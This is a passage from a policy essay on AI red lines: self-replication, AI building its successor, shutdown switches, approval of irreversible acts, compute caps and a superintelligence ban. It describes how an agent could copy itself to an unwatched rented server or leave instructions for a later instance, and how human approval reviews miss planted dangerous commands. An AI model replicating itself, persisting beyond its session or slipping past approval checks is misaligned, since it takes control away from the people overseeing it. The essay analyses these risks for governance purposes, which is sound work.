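The existing proposals weaken this limit unnecessarily by focusing on what systems are able to do. The scientists in Beijing opposed developing AI that *can* replicate itself, and the Global Call's example has similar wording. But ability grows gradually, and the critic of the Call also noted that models keep improving on the relevant tests without passing any obvious threshold. The Call's organisers cite a forecast with a median date of 2027 for systems that can copy themselves and spread across the internet. A ban on the ability could therefore be out of date before any treaty came into force, while a ban on the act of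 self-replication would make just as much sense afterwards.

An agent would probably first cross this limit while doing something ordinary. Developers often let an agent start more instances of the same model to divide up a large job. If the agent has general permission to use whatever computing it needs, it might start one on a rented server that nobody watches, without anyone having specifically approved or refused that step. An agent can also achieve much the same result without moving its weights, by leaving instructions for a later instance, as one did in the British tests.

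One way to close this gap is to require a named person to approve each place where a model runs. If a copy runs somewhere unapproved, the developer has to respond first, and can easily do so by deleting it. After that, the company that rents out the server has to act. If the copy reaches a country whose government won't help, there may be nobody left who can respond, so this limit is much stronger on the first day of a breach than a month later.

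A limit on AI building its successor is harder to hold. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has asked companies to limit recursive self-improvement, according to AI Safety Connect. He had also called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). But the laboratories already hand parts of this work to AI every month, so the first slices have already been taken. The first slice against the rule itself would be a change in what counts as a person taking part in the work. For example, a research director who used to design the next model would instead approve a design that she had an afternoon to read.

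OpenAI's 2025 framework contains a more exact version of the limit. If AI produced a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and kept up that pace for several months, the company says it would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If "several months" means three, the company would get through about three generations before it could confirm that it had reached the threshold. The framework also has an earlier trigger, an AI agent that is a superhuman research scientist, but whether an agent meets it is a matter of judgment.

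The people in a laboratory who would notice a breach are also the ones who would lose their competitive lead by reporting it. The campaigners therefore want governments to turn the companies' own limits into one shared threshold, enforced by an independent authority and verified by outside auditors who choose what to test and can publish what they find.

A government that drew this line would risk its own credibility. Altman and Powers (2022) observed in *When Redlines Fail*, a *Foreign Affairs* article, that an adversary can ignore a red line, and the government that drew it then has to carry out its threat or be seen to back down. President Obama faced this choice over Syria. In 2012 he said that using chemical weapons there would cross a red line, and a year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. He asked Congress to approve air strikes, found little support, and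 accepted a Russian plan for Syria to surrender its declared chemical weapons. The plan removed a large stockpile, but Syrian forces used sarin again in 2017, and the episode became the standard example of an American bluff.

A president who had promised to close any laboratory that let AI build its own successor might find that his army and treasury relied on the laboratory he had to close. Altman and Powers did not conclude that governments should give up red lines. A smaller automatic penalty, such as three months without new chips, would be easier to carry out and would not require the president to make a brave decision when the limit was crossed.

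### Shutting systems down and approving what they do

Everyone claims to accept that people must be able to switch AI off. Developers at the Paris meeting promised to provide ways of interrupting their models, Libnanews reported. One of the Global Call's examples would ban systems that people could not terminate immediately if they lost control of them. An advantage of an off switch is that anyone can test it, but OpenAI did not learn that its own did not work until it needed it in September 2026.

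However, an engineer may be able to cut the power to a system that her organisation can no longer do without. Suppose the imaginary firm turned off its purchasing agent for a day in spring. The officer would spend two extra hours placing orders. If the firm turned it off for a day a year after the officer had left, the switch would work just as well, but forty orders would go unplaced and nobody would know which ones were urgent.

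The first slice here is likely to be an exemption from the shutdown tests. A hospital or a power company will ask to leave out one system because stopping it could hurt people. A laboratory may ask the same for the software that monitors its other AI systems. Each request is reasonable on its own, but together the exemptions would cover the systems that people would have the most trouble stopping in an emergency.

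Regular shutdown drills would help more than a promise. An organisation could turn each system off on a date fixed in advance and do the work another way for a day. If the drill took two hours of extra work one year and three days the next, managers would see how much more dependent they had become while they could still hire somebody. The operator has to run the drill but will be tempted to skip it in a busy month, so a regulator or an insurer should see the result.

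Requiring approval for each irreversible act is meant to save human attention for the moments that need it. If an agent takes 400 actions a day and 8 of them are impossible to undo, a person can read those eight requests properly, but nobody would read all 400. This is an improvement, but it may not be enough. Anthropic's testers missed most of the planted dangerous commands even at the start of a session, before they had time to get bored. Claude's users were much more willing to reject a whole plan, so showing people a plan in ordinary language, with its consequences, would probably work better than showing them a single line of code.

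If irreversible acts need approval, someone who wants fewer interruptions can argue that deleted files stay in a backup for thirty days, that a seller can refund a payment, and that the sender of a mistaken email can send a correction. The list of acts that need approval would shrink, with a sensible explanation for each removal. Reversible acts can also add up to an irreversible one. If the purchasing agent cancels one order from a small supplier, the firm can reorder next week. If the agent cancels fifty in three months, the supplier may close.

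The user is supposed to respond, but the developer usually writes the list, and developers sell more when their agents interrupt less. An insurer that pays for mistakes would have more reason to make the list strict. A user who disagrees can at least respond easily, by taking a permission back at once.

### Compute and superintelligence

A cap on the computing power used to train a model is the easiest of these limits to measure, because a large training run needs a lot of chips and electricity. Choosing the level is harder. European law presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and an American order of 2023, since revoked, required companies to report training above 10²⁶, but neither figure was a cap or marks the point where danger starts. A fixed cap would also weaken as training methods improved. If better methods halved the computing needed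 for a given ability every year, then after three years a model trained exactly at the cap would match one that used to need eight times as much. A laboratory's first small step around the cap might be to move computing from training to a later stage that the cap didn't count. The governments that host the data centres would then have to rewrite the definition.

The ban on superintelligence has the opposite problem. The idea is memorable, but nobody knows how to tell when a system is superintelligent. The signatories partly avoid this by asking for a ban on *development*, so that a court could look at what a company was trying to do. But a company can change its stated aim. It could remove the word "superintelligence" from its website and announce a drug discovery system that was better than any chemist. A second system might surpass every physicist. These would be the first small steps toward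 superintelligence, and patients or engineers would want each one.

A company could also try to have the conditions for lifting the ban declared met. "Broad scientific consensus" has no numerical threshold, so a government eager to proceed could appoint a panel and announce that the panel had found a consensus.

A serious objection to such a ban is that delaying superintelligence could let many people die. About 62 million people die every year. If superintelligence could prevent even 5 per cent of those deaths, each year of delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. Supporters of the ban should not dismiss a loss this large. But counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, a year's delay would save as many lives in expectation if it cut the chance of everybody dying by about 0.04 percentage points, since 0.04 per cent of 8.2 billion is roughly 3 million.

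Many people who think the risk is small would still accept that a careful year of delay could lower it by that much. They disagree with the signatories about whether the year would be careful. If one country stopped and a more reckless one continued, the delay could raise the risk, and the 3 million lives would then be lost without any gain in safety.

The United States and China would therefore have to respond together, and before anyone reached the line, since they may be unable to respond afterwards. Players in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments did badly when nobody knew where the danger began, and the usual remedy is to stop at a visible point well before it. For superintelligence, the available points are a limit on training or a rule about successors. A government that wanted the ban would have to defend a limit whose first breach looks harmless.
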